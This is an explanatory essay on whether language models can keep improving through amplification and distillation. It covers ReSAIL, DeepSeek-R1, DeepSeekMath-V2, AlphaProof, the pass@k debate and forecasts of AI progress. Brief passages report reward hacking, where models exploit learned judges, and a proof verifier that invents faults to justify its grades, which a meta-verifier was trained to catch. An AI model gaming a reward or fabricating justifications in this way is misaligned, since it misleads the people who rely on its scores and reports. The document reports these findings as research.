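### When the amplified model gets worse

The amplified model may also lose its ability to use extra help. *ReSAIL* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that learn from notes on their own past attempts. In each cycle, the model tried a set of tasks and summarised what had happened. One copy of the model, the teacher, then made predictions using the summary, and another copy, the student, learned to make the same predictions without it. The trained student then served as both teacher and student in the next cycle.

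They tested two existing versions of this method, SDPO and OEL, with and without their proposed repair, ReSAIL. The table shows Qwen3-8B's success rates on unfamiliar household tasks in a text-based simulation.

| Method | Start | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO | 57.0% | 66.1% | 64.1% | 49.2% |
| SDPO with ReSAIL | 57.0% | 72.1% | 73.2% | 75.3% |
| OEL | 57.0% | 66.7% | 61.7% | 41.4% |
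| OEL with ReSAIL | 57.0% | 70.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% |

Without ReSAIL, both methods ended below the model's starting level. Jin and colleagues traced part of the problem to the teacher by giving successive versions of a smaller model the same tasks and summaries. Under one version of the training, the success rate with summaries fell from 61.5% after the first cycle to 44.8% after the third. Training the student only to act without summaries had made it worse at using them, so it became a worse teacher. This illustrates Christiano's point that one model can be as strong as another but respond less well to amplification.

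ReSAIL concentrates training on the steps where the summary changes the teacher's predictions most. It also trains the student to keep matching the teacher's predictions when the student has the summary. With this second part, the smaller model's success rate with summaries rose from 58.9% to 70.3% between the first and third cycles.

Much of the repair may come from keeping the model from changing too much. When Jin and colleagues preserved the student's predictions without using summaries, its final success rate without help was 65.9%, close to the 67.2% with the full method and far above the 45.6% with neither. Their margins of error come from testing each trained model three times, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs. But the difference between rising and collapsing success rates is large, and ReSAIL hadn't reached a clear stopping point after three cycles.

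Using a separate, stronger teacher avoids this problem, but it doesn't test whether a model can keep improving from its own answers. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (Cao, Sathe and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1, which stayed fixed throughout, to teach smaller models. Its method, ProD, penalises a student for repeating steps that have already failed. Qwen3-4B averaged 55.3% on two tasks before training, 74.2% after ordinary imitation and 78.0% after one round of ProD, compared with 80.7% for GPT-4.1. A second round brought further gains for students that still lagged behind the teacher.

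### DeepSeek-R1 and the failed tree search

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for far longer on maths, programming and logic problems with checkable answers. The model learned through reinforcement learning, without examples of human reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that over 10,400 training steps, the share of AIME problems the model answered correctly in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

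For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program gave a reward r to each according to whether it was correct. (A smaller check made sure that the answer had the right format.) Training then made an answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

If four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. This is a very small round of amplification and distillation, in which the model makes several attempts and then becomes more likely to repeat the successful ones. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question.

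R1-Zero's answers also grew longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches. After 8,200 training steps, DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and length jumped, so the earlier limit had been limiting the model's accuracy. But the improved model used more computation per answer. Part of its progress therefore came from learning to amplify itself, not from learning to produce equally good answers with less computation.

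DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search early in R1's development but abandoned it. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the search needed a value model to judge partial solutions, and that model was hard to train. Without good values, the search couldn't produce better answers for the language model to learn from, so the cycle of repeated improvement never started.

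Go makes this easier in two ways. A Go position has at most 362 possible moves, while a language model may choose each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 or more. Every Go position is also a complete state of the game, whereas a partial solution may contain an error that the model later corrects, or a good idea that it never finishes. DeepSeek had similar trouble rewarding individual reasoning steps, because it was hard to define a step or decide whether it was correct.

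Learned judges also created a risk of reward hacking, in which a model finds answers that score well without being good. DeepSeek therefore avoided neural reward models for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks. The full R1 model needed them for general tasks that have no simple check, but DeepSeek used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage, because more steps risked teaching the model to exploit the judge.

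R1's training also included one round of a larger cycle. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), an intermediate model generated candidate answers, and DeepSeek selected the best and mixed them with other material to make about 800,000 training examples. DeepSeek trained the model on these examples, then applied reinforcement learning again. DeepSeek didn't keep repeating the cycle until the gains stopped, so we can't tell from R1 how far such a cycle could improve a model.

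DeepSeek's difficulty with tree search in training R1 doesn't rule out the method for other language models. *DeepSearch* (2025) built tree search into reinforcement learning for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and reported an average of 62.95% on maths benchmarks, a record for that size at the time, with 5.7 times fewer GPU hours. It attributes the plateaus in ordinary training to too little exploration. This is one result on a small model, but it suggests that DeepSeek's difficulty depended on how it ran the search.

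### Improving the verifier along with the model

A correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, and many proofs have no final answer to check. DeepSeek's later project, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), therefore trained a language model as a verifier to judge whole proofs. The project started with 17,503 competition problems, and mathematicians graded a sample of machine-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and predict its grade, and a generator then learned to write proofs that the verifier graded highly.

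The first verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right grade while inventing faults to justify it. Shao and colleagues trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults were real. With its feedback, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's grades stayed equally accurate.

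As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, so Shao and colleagues amplified the verifier too. For each new proof, they ran many independent analyses, used the meta-verifier to check any reported faults, and trained the next verifier on the resulting grades. If each analysis independently had a 10% chance of finding a subtle error, 64 of them would have a 99.9% chance of finding it at least once. The meta-verifier matters because running more analyses also produces more false reports. If each analysis had a 2% chance of inventing an error in a correct proof, there would be a 73% chance that at least one of the 64 did so.

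This automatic grading completely replaced human grading in the last two rounds, and it agreed well with experts in spot checks. The loop had started from human judgements but no longer needed people to grade each harder batch of proofs.

With extensive search, the final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in North America, where the best human score was 90. Experts checked its highest-scoring proofs. For each problem, the search started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. These results are for the amplified model and don't show how well it does with one attempt.

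Shao and colleagues also compared single attempts on 91 easier problems, where their model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category. But their own verifier graded the attempts, and their generator had been trained to satisfy that kind of verifier, which may have given it an advantage. The expert-graded competition results are stronger evidence that the loop produced real mathematical ability, though they don't show how many more rounds it could have continued.

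### AlphaProof's exact verifier

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in July 2024, writes proofs in Lean, a formal language with a checker that accepts only valid steps, so its verifier needs no training. AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning method and trains on the proofs it finds, which helps it find harder ones.

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program that solved the geometry problem, it scored at silver-medal level. People had translated the problems into Lean beforehand, and some solutions took up to three days, far longer than contestants have. AlphaProof also trained on variations of the contest problems during that time, so it was still learning from its own improved answers while working on a single problem.

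The two problems the system failed to solve were both in combinatorics. Lean prevents the system from learning invalid proofs, but it can't reward a proof that the search never finds. It also can't check whether the formal version of a problem matches what the original author intended. An exact verifier therefore removes an important cause of stalling, but finding the first success is still difficult.

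### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning on checkable answers teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. They often use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

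pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is about 99%. Raising that chance to 60% through training greatly helps a user who makes one attempt, but the model could already find the answer in 256 attempts.

In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), they found that training often raised the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1). When k was large, however, they found that it did not raise the share solved at least once in k attempts (pass@k), and sometimes lowered it.

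Pass@k is the score of an amplified model that makes k attempts and has an exact verifier to pick the right one. If training doesn't raise pass@k, each round brings the raw model closer to an amplified model that isn't improving, so progress would stop at roughly what the base model could already do with many attempts. In Go, by contrast, the amplified player also became far stronger.

The most direct explanation is that training can only reinforce solutions that the model finds. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. Sixteen attempts will include a right answer 1.6% of the time, and an even chance would take about 700 attempts. In most rounds, the model learns nothing from that problem, while training on easier ones may make its answers less varied. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which first-attempt accuracy rose while the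 variety of answers and performance on unfamiliar problems declined.

By contrast, *ProRL* (Mingjie Liu and colleagues, 2025) claims in its full title that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries". *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes several studies that found large increases in pass@k. It suggests that these increases occur because training can improve simple skills the model already has some success with, then combine them into longer solutions that the base model couldn't produce.

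Suppose a problem requires 20 independent steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It would solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raised its success on each step to 95%, it would solve the long problem 36% of the time. Each skill would only have become more reliable, but a problem that was out of reach in practice would now be solvable. The two sides may be describing the same change, one in terms of individual steps and the other in terms of whole problems.

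This explanation depends on having shorter problems to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* similarly argues that ordinary training can't get past the base model's limits because the hardest problems provide no reward. It proposes adding structure that makes some success possible first. If that works, the limit that Yue and colleagues found comes from a particular way of training, not from reinforcement learning in general.

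Neither small nor very large values of k can settle the dispute alone. EvoCoT's models learned to solve some problems that they had failed eight times, but a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem fails eight times in a row about two thirds of the time. With a very large k, a model can succeed by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 63% chance of finding the right one within 1,000 attempts. Better evidence would come from proofs or programs, which are hard to get right by chance, and from problems the base model fails even after a very large number of attempts.

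### What makes the loops stop?

Weak verification best explains why the models in Song and colleagues' experiments stopped improving early, because they had only their own judgement to correct them. DeepSeekMath-V2 supports this explanation, since its developers continued the loop by improving the verifier alongside the generator. But Lin's programming models collapsed even with an automatic check, so a good verifier isn't enough if training is unstable.

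Lost diversity is harder to separate from the other causes. It can result from a verifier that rejects unusual right answers, as in the invented example, or from training that rewards whatever already works. It makes later rounds less useful because selecting among attempts helps only if they differ. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that training on new synthetic data can overwrite knowledge from earlier rounds. A model may therefore score higher on one benchmark while getting worse at other tasks.

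A fixed set of problems can also stop helping a model improve, even if the verifier is exact and the model's answers stay varied. R1-Zero's method gets no signal from problems that the model always solves or never solves. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can produce rapid progress followed by a stop. A better model produces more correct answers to train on, which improves it further, until the gains saturate. The paper also proves that, under some conditions, moving from easy tasks to hard ones gives better guarantees than training on a fixed mixture.

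Self-play in Go largely avoids this shortage because the opponent improves along with the program. Language models need a source of new problems at the right level. One source is variations of a hard problem, which AlphaProof used, but a verifier must also be able to judge the answers.

Model size seems to affect whether a model improves at all more than how many rounds it keeps improving. Song and colleagues' smallest models usually gained nothing from judging their own answers, and EvoCoT helped Llama least because Llama often couldn't write good reasoning even when it had the answer. But among the models that did improve, the one with 72 billion parameters stopped improving about as quickly as the one with 7 billion.

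### Do these results apply to frontier models?

That progress stops after two or three rounds is weak evidence about the most capable models. Most of the repeated experiments used models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, a few benchmarks and short training runs. A round also isn't a standard amount of training. One cycle of ReSAIL had 30 updates, while R1-Zero took thousands of small steps without dividing them into rounds. A developer with more computation could collect more attempts, add new problems and use a separate verifier, each of which might change when progress stops.

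Song and colleagues' larger models didn't keep improving for more rounds than their smaller ones, which gives some reason to doubt that size alone delays a stall. But those models came from an older generation that hadn't been trained extensively to reason. The relative gap also grew with pretraining compute when the verification method was reliable. A frontier model might therefore gain more from each round, even if it exhausted a fixed set of problems in just as few rounds.

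Experiments on frontier models are rare and often test something other than training on improved answers. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six commercial models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 usually signaled that it was finished within three rounds. GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs, and Stroganov extended one of those runs from the usual limit of 20 rounds to 101. The models' weights never changed, so these numbers measure a tendency to continue editing, not a limit on ability.

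R1-Zero and DeepSeekMath-V2 are closer than the small self-training loops to what a frontier developer would do, and both improved far more. They worked mainly on maths and programming problems, where tests, known answers or expert-trained verifiers can catch many mistakes. The experiments with weak verifiers, where improvement stopped early, are more relevant to work such as business strategy or long-term policy, where experts disagree about which answers are good and results take years to arrive.

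## What does a possible stall mean for forecasts of AI progress?

In 2025, Ord gave the literal form of iterated distillation and amplification perhaps a 10% chance of working for language models. A scenario published the same year made it one of two breakthroughs that lead to superhuman programmers in 2027. Much of the disagreement is about how far repeated rounds of amplification and distillation can improve language models, and there is little direct public evidence on this.

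### Forecasts since January 2025

In January 2025, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 is mainly useful for training its successor. When o1 solves a hard problem, OpenAI can cut the dead ends out of its reasoning and train the next model on the clean version. That model starts with better intuitions, so it can solve harder problems, and those solutions supply the next round of training data. Gwern compared this improvement to AlphaGo's rising Elo curves. A company doing this might never release its strongest models, because it could use the same computers to train something better and cheaper.

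Gwern acknowledged that this kind of training might be a one-time trick for raising benchmark scores. Commenters asked where the feedback would come from outside maths and programming. One said that o1 had reached the right answer with a wrong proof on nearly every problem in a Putnam competition, so even in maths, checking the final answer could reward bad reasoning.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, a fictional company called OpenBrain gets iterated distillation and amplification to work in March 2027. Its model thinks for longer, uses tools and consults other AIs. OpenBrain keeps the best results and uses reinforcement learning to train the model to reach them with less thinking. Together with a new kind of memory that doesn't rely on written text, this produces Agent-3, a superhuman programmer. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human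 programmers at 30 times human speed. Its algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast, because more programming doesn't remove the other bottlenecks. In July 2025, the scenario's forecasters made their median date for a superhuman programmer a year and a half later, though they still considered 2027 a serious possibility.

In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord put the chance that the literal procedure would work at less than 50%, then said "maybe" 10%. He thought there was a substantial chance that something like it could work. A method that trains a model on its best solutions but still lets it reason in writing before answering would presumably count as something like it, so the 10% doesn't apply to most of what AI companies are known to do.

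Later that year, Ord (2025) wrote in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that nobody had yet seen a laboratory succeed with the method on language models, which "should give pause". He suggested that distillation might level off quickly, each step might need a larger model, the rounds might be too slow or too numerous, or the engineering might take years. Only the first is clearly a stall. The others would make progress slower or more expensive, but someone forecasting progress by 2030 may have to treat them the same way.

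In another interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, August 2026), Ord gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, which he defined as AI that could take over the world and that at least doubles the speed of scientific progress. His 80% interval ran from about three years away to more than 100. He thought AI systems that help improve their successors probably wouldn't cause an explosion in capabilities, but he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. The published summary gives no new probability for iterated distillation and amplification, so the 10% remains a 2025 estimate.

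Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports that many experts moved their forecast dates for AGI later, then began moving them earlier again within months. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view two months later. Changes this fast suggest that forecasts depend heavily on people's impressions of the latest models.

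### What would a stall change?

A stall might affect the price of advanced AI more than the date it first appears. In Go, the network was superhuman only when amplified with search. If the same happens with language models, a company could demonstrate superhuman work but would have to pay for the extra computation every time.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord imagines a model that would need 10,000 times GPT-4's training computation to have transformative effects, and would then cost a dollar an hour to run. If the company had to get the same ability from extra computation during use, the price could be $10,000 an hour. Few customers would pay that, so the effects on the economy would at first be small. The extra computation would also limit how many copies could run at once. As Ord notes, if each task needs 100 times as much computation, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks.

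The price of using the system would probably fall after the first demonstration. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that AI costs might fall by up to a factor of ten each year, which would reduce $10,000 to a dollar in four years. Ord replied that costs must eventually stop falling, possibly while the system is still too expensive for almost all tasks. If distillation keeps working, a company could avoid this expensive period by releasing a cheap model with the same ability. A forecast therefore needs separate dates for the first demonstration at any price and for when the system costs less than a person.

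A stall also needn't stop progress by other routes. A company could use its amplified model to write high-quality training data for an entirely new model, and Ord thinks this might allow the scaling of pretraining to resume. The new model might be larger than the old one and stall at a higher level of performance.

### How much computation would more training take?

Even if a model could keep improving, the computation might become too expensive. In October 2025, Ord used two charts that OpenAI had published for o1 to estimate how reinforcement learning compares with longer reasoning. Each chart covers roughly a hundredfold increase in computation.

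| Change | Accuracy on AIME maths problems |
|---|---|
| 100 times as much computation per answer | From about 20% to 80% |
| 100 times as much reinforcement learning | From about 33% to 66% |

A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improves performance about half as much as a tenfold increase in computation per answer, so matching a hundredfold increase in computation per answer would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart for o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model, fits this estimate. It shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

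The early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training computation because companies started with so little of it. If reinforcement learning takes 1% as much computation as pretraining, making it ten times larger raises the total by about 9%. If it takes as much as pretraining, as a chart from xAI suggested for Grok 4 in July 2025, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded that companies could make perhaps one more tenfold increase before further gains from reinforcement learning required much more total computation.

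He also estimated that an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining computation as GPT-3, which he treated as equivalent to 1,000 times as much computation per answer. This conversion is very uncertain. Ord elsewhere cites a range in which ten times the computation per answer is worth between three and ten times the pretraining. With that range, the estimate varies from 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to about 240 million times.

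The comparison of slopes is rough too. OpenAI removed the numbers from the computation axis of its o1 charts, and both of Ord's main examples come from one company and one kind of maths test. Replies to his estimate raised other objections:

- The xAI chart had no numbers either, and reinforcement learning for language models was still new, so companies might become much more efficient at it.
- Companies had a strong incentive to find a cheaper method, as researchers had done when they simplified training on human preferences. Another participant answered that a strong incentive doesn't tell a forecaster whether the discovery will take two years or 20.
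- Performance may depend heavily on the training recipe, in which case a slope from one company's early models says little about later ones.

Better algorithms and chips also reduce the cost of any given improvement. Another response to Ord's essays put the combined gain at a little over fourfold a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years. At that rate, if reinforcement learning benefits as much as other training does, a company with a constant budget would need about 6.4 years to reach the equivalent of 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, and 9.6 years to reach a million times. Progress would continue, though far more slowly than in 2024 and 2025.

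Ord also found that when companies first turned ordinary models into reasoning models, most of the improvement came from letting them reason for much longer, about 30 times longer in one example. Training improved accuracy less when the length of the reasoning stayed the same, so it improved the amplified model more than the raw one. The literal distillation and amplification procedure needs training to improve the raw model more.

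### Do language models have a measurable ceiling?

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to predict where reinforcement learning would level off. They used more than 400,000 hours of computing on individual graphics processors (GPU-hours), mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems with checkable answers. Every 100 training steps, they tested it on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of the training data, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted the average share of right answers to the curve

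R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the training computation, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises.

For ScaleRL, the best recipe tested, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted the scores over the next 50,000. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the scores up to 45,000.

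The ceiling depended on the training method. The software that generated answers and the software that trained the model on them computed slightly different probabilities for the same text. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. A developer using the less precise version could have mistaken a numerical problem for the limit of what the model could learn. Changing the loss function also raised the ceiling. Other changes, such as the order of the training problems, mostly affected how quickly the model approached it.

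Some recipes that led at first had lower ceilings and fell behind later. Model size mattered too. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, the larger model overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation. Similarly, larger networks usually reached higher plateaus in board games.

Khatri and colleagues define the curve for a fixed model and fixed training data, so these ceilings aren't general limits on language models. The model trained on the same problems several times, and a developer who adds harder problems or switches to a larger model moves to a different curve. The models also reasoned at length before answering, so the study doesn't show how much of that reasoning they could learn to skip.

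It is also hard to tell from an unfinished run whether a ceiling exists. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the curve above with a simpler one,

R(C) = R₀ + b · log(C/C_ref)

where R₀ is now the score at a reference amount of computation, C_ref, and b is the slope. Every tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of points, with no levelling off. Both curves fitted the measured part of the training runs almost perfectly. Their predictions for maths were highly reliable up to about twice the computation used for the fit, while those for programming and planning varied more. Ord's estimate involves increases of 10,000 times or more, far beyond the range in which either curve has been reliable.

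Early data contain little information about A. When C is much smaller than C_mid, the gain in Khatri and colleagues' formula is close to

(A − R₀) · (C/C_mid)^B

so a higher ceiling reached later can look the same as a lower ceiling reached sooner. Suppose two recipes both start at 20%, with B equal to 1. One has a ceiling of 60% and a midpoint of 10 units of computation, while the other has a ceiling of 90% and a midpoint of 17.5. After one unit they score 23.6% and 23.8%. After 100 units they score 56% and 80%.

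### What does the public record show?

Public results don't show a general stall. An AI system has disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture by connecting two areas of mathematics that nobody had known to be related. Ord told Wiblin that this was impressive, but that AI systems hadn't yet shown they could choose interesting questions or invent new branches of mathematics.

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to where progress will stop. Ord notes that AI repeatedly goes from weak to nearly perfect scores on benchmarks, but nobody knows how many abilities it still has to master. A benchmark also can't measure further progress once models score nearly perfectly on it.

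There is less evidence about the speed of AI research. Ord thinks programming may not be what limits it, because researchers also have to invent new designs and decide which experiments to run, which current systems haven't shown they can do. Models could therefore take over much of the programming without making research twice as fast.

Public results can't show whether iterated distillation and amplification is contributing to progress. Companies change pretraining, reinforcement learning and reasoning length at the same time, so one method could stall while improvements in the others keep scores rising.

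Undisclosed training is even harder to judge. Gwern expected outsiders to miss many intermediate models, just as Go players never saw most versions of AlphaZero. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI used many runs of o1 to generate training data for o3. He also notes that the European Union's AI Act requires oversight only when a company places a model on the EU market, so a company could greatly improve a model internally before regulators had to examine it.

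A company with a cheap and much stronger model would have good commercial reasons to sell it, but might hold it back for safety reasons or use it for its own research. The lack of a public success should therefore count for more if outsiders would probably have heard of one. If a forecaster starts with Ord's 10%, and a working method would have had a 50% chance of becoming public by now, the lack of one lowers the probability to about 5%. If the chance was only 20%, the probability falls to about 8%. The evidence is weak in either case, and it gets weaker if companies keep more of their best models private.

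### Why forecasts should separate tasks by how easy they are to check

*AI 2027* and Ord agree that training on improved answers works best where a computer can check the result, but they differ over how soon it will work elsewhere. In *AI 2027*, models become good enough by 2027 to judge more subjective things, such as the quality of a piece of work, so OpenBrain can use this training on many more tasks. Research taste remains difficult to train even in that scenario, because feedback takes longer and there is less data.

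Ord is more doubtful. He said in the 2026 interview with Wiblin that the recent large gains were concentrated in tasks with checkable answers, where a model can try repeatedly and learn from the attempts that work. To learn to run a café profitably this way, an AI might first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. The experiments with weak verifiers support this concern, since models that judged their own answers soon stopped improving.

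Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that models can handle software tasks about 20 times as long when the results are easy and cheap to check as they can on METR's set of tasks, measured by how long the work takes people. The researcher had expected a factor of only about four. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, models handle work a third to half as long as on METR's set.

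The explanation is a form of amplification in which the model writes a set of tests, then spends a very long time improving its program until it passes them. This shows that a verifier can make extra computation very useful, but it doesn't show that distillation can make the same work require much less computation.

If the difference is only a delay, it may be short. *AI 2027* reports METR's finding that the length of tasks models could complete had doubled about every four months since 2024. At that rate, task length would grow by a factor of 20 in about 17 months. But if models can complete longer tasks because verification has improved, work that is hard to check may not follow the same trend. A forecast that averages programming with business strategy could then be wrong about both.

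### Two ladders that begin alike

The first round of amplification and distillation gives almost no evidence of where progress will stall. Suppose two developers start with raw models rated zero, and the best human is rated 2,500. As in the earlier invented example, each round takes the first developer's raw model from a rating of s to 800 + 0.6s. The second developer loses less in distillation, so each round takes its model from s to 800 + 0.8s. Both models are rated 800 after one round, but the first developer's ratings level off at 2,000, below the best human, while the second's level off at 4,000.

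| Round | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 800 | 800 |
| 2 | 1,280 | 1,440 |
| 3 | 1,568 | 1,952 |
| 4 | 1,741 | 2,362 |
| 5 | 1,844 | 2,689 |
| Stopping point | 2,000 | 4,000 |

The models are equally strong after one round. The second developer's model passes the best human in the fifth round, while the first developer's never does.

In this example, the forecaster can estimate the stopping point from the rate at which the gains shrink. If each gain is a fraction r of the one before, and the latest gain is Δ, the model still has

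Δ · r / (1 − r)

points to gain. After two rounds, the first developer's latest gain is 480, which is 0.6 times the previous one. The formula gives another 720 points and correctly predicts a stopping point of 2,000.

Small errors in the ratings can change this estimate a lot. A 100-game match between the first developer's round 1 and round 2 models would measure the difference in their ratings with a typical error of about 73 points. If the round 2 rating were 80 points too high, r would appear to be 0.7 and the predicted stopping point would be about 2,667, above the best human. If it were 80 points too low, the prediction would be 1,600. More games would reduce the error, but the estimate becomes more sensitive to any remaining error as r approaches 1. The predicted remaining gain is four times the latest gain when r is 0.8 and nine times when r is 0.9.

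In real training, r may not be constant. The learning rate changed during AlphaGo Zero's long run. A language model can run out of useful problems, and a developer can then add new ones. Any such change can move the stopping point after the forecaster has estimated it. Waiting for more rounds helps, but by the time the difference in the example is obvious, the second developer's model is already close to the best human.

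### What should a forecaster measure each round?

Published benchmark scores often reflect the amount of reasoning and any outside tools used, as well as the model's own ability. To predict a stall, a forecaster needs to measure these separately, using the same unseen tasks and computing budgets each time. Some tasks should be hard enough that even the best people fail them, because otherwise the model may reach the top score before it stops improving.

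| Measurement after each round | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Raw model's score | Gains shrink quickly over several rounds |
| Amplified model's score | Extra computation adds less than it did before |
| Share of the amplified model's gain that the next raw model keeps | Distillation loses more each time |
| Chance of at least one right answer in many attempts | It falls while the single-attempt score rises |
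| Verifier's errors, checked by people or an exact test | The model produces more wrong answers that pass |
| Computation and new problems used | Each further gain costs much more |

Forecasters can't always tell from the raw score alone why progress has slowed. Suppose two developers' raw models both improve from 60% to 64% after another round. One developer's amplified model scored 80%, so distillation captured only a fifth of the possible gain, and a larger network or better training might capture more. The other's amplified model scored 65%, so distillation captured four-fifths of the possible gain and left little more to learn from that amplified model. That developer needs a better search, a better verifier or harder problems.

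For a language model, the raw score should include at least one test in which the model writes no reasoning, because the literal procedure aims to improve immediate answers. A second test with a fixed amount of reasoning would show progress in the broader methods that Ord considered more promising. If the model improves only when it can write more, the forecaster should attribute the gain to using more computation per answer.

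Repeating the training from different random starting points would show how much of a change comes from chance. This is expensive for a large model, but a developer could do it with smaller models and check whether their results in each round predict the large model's. The forecaster should also write down a prediction before each round. If a curve with a ceiling and one without both predict the next result well, the forecast should include both possibilities.
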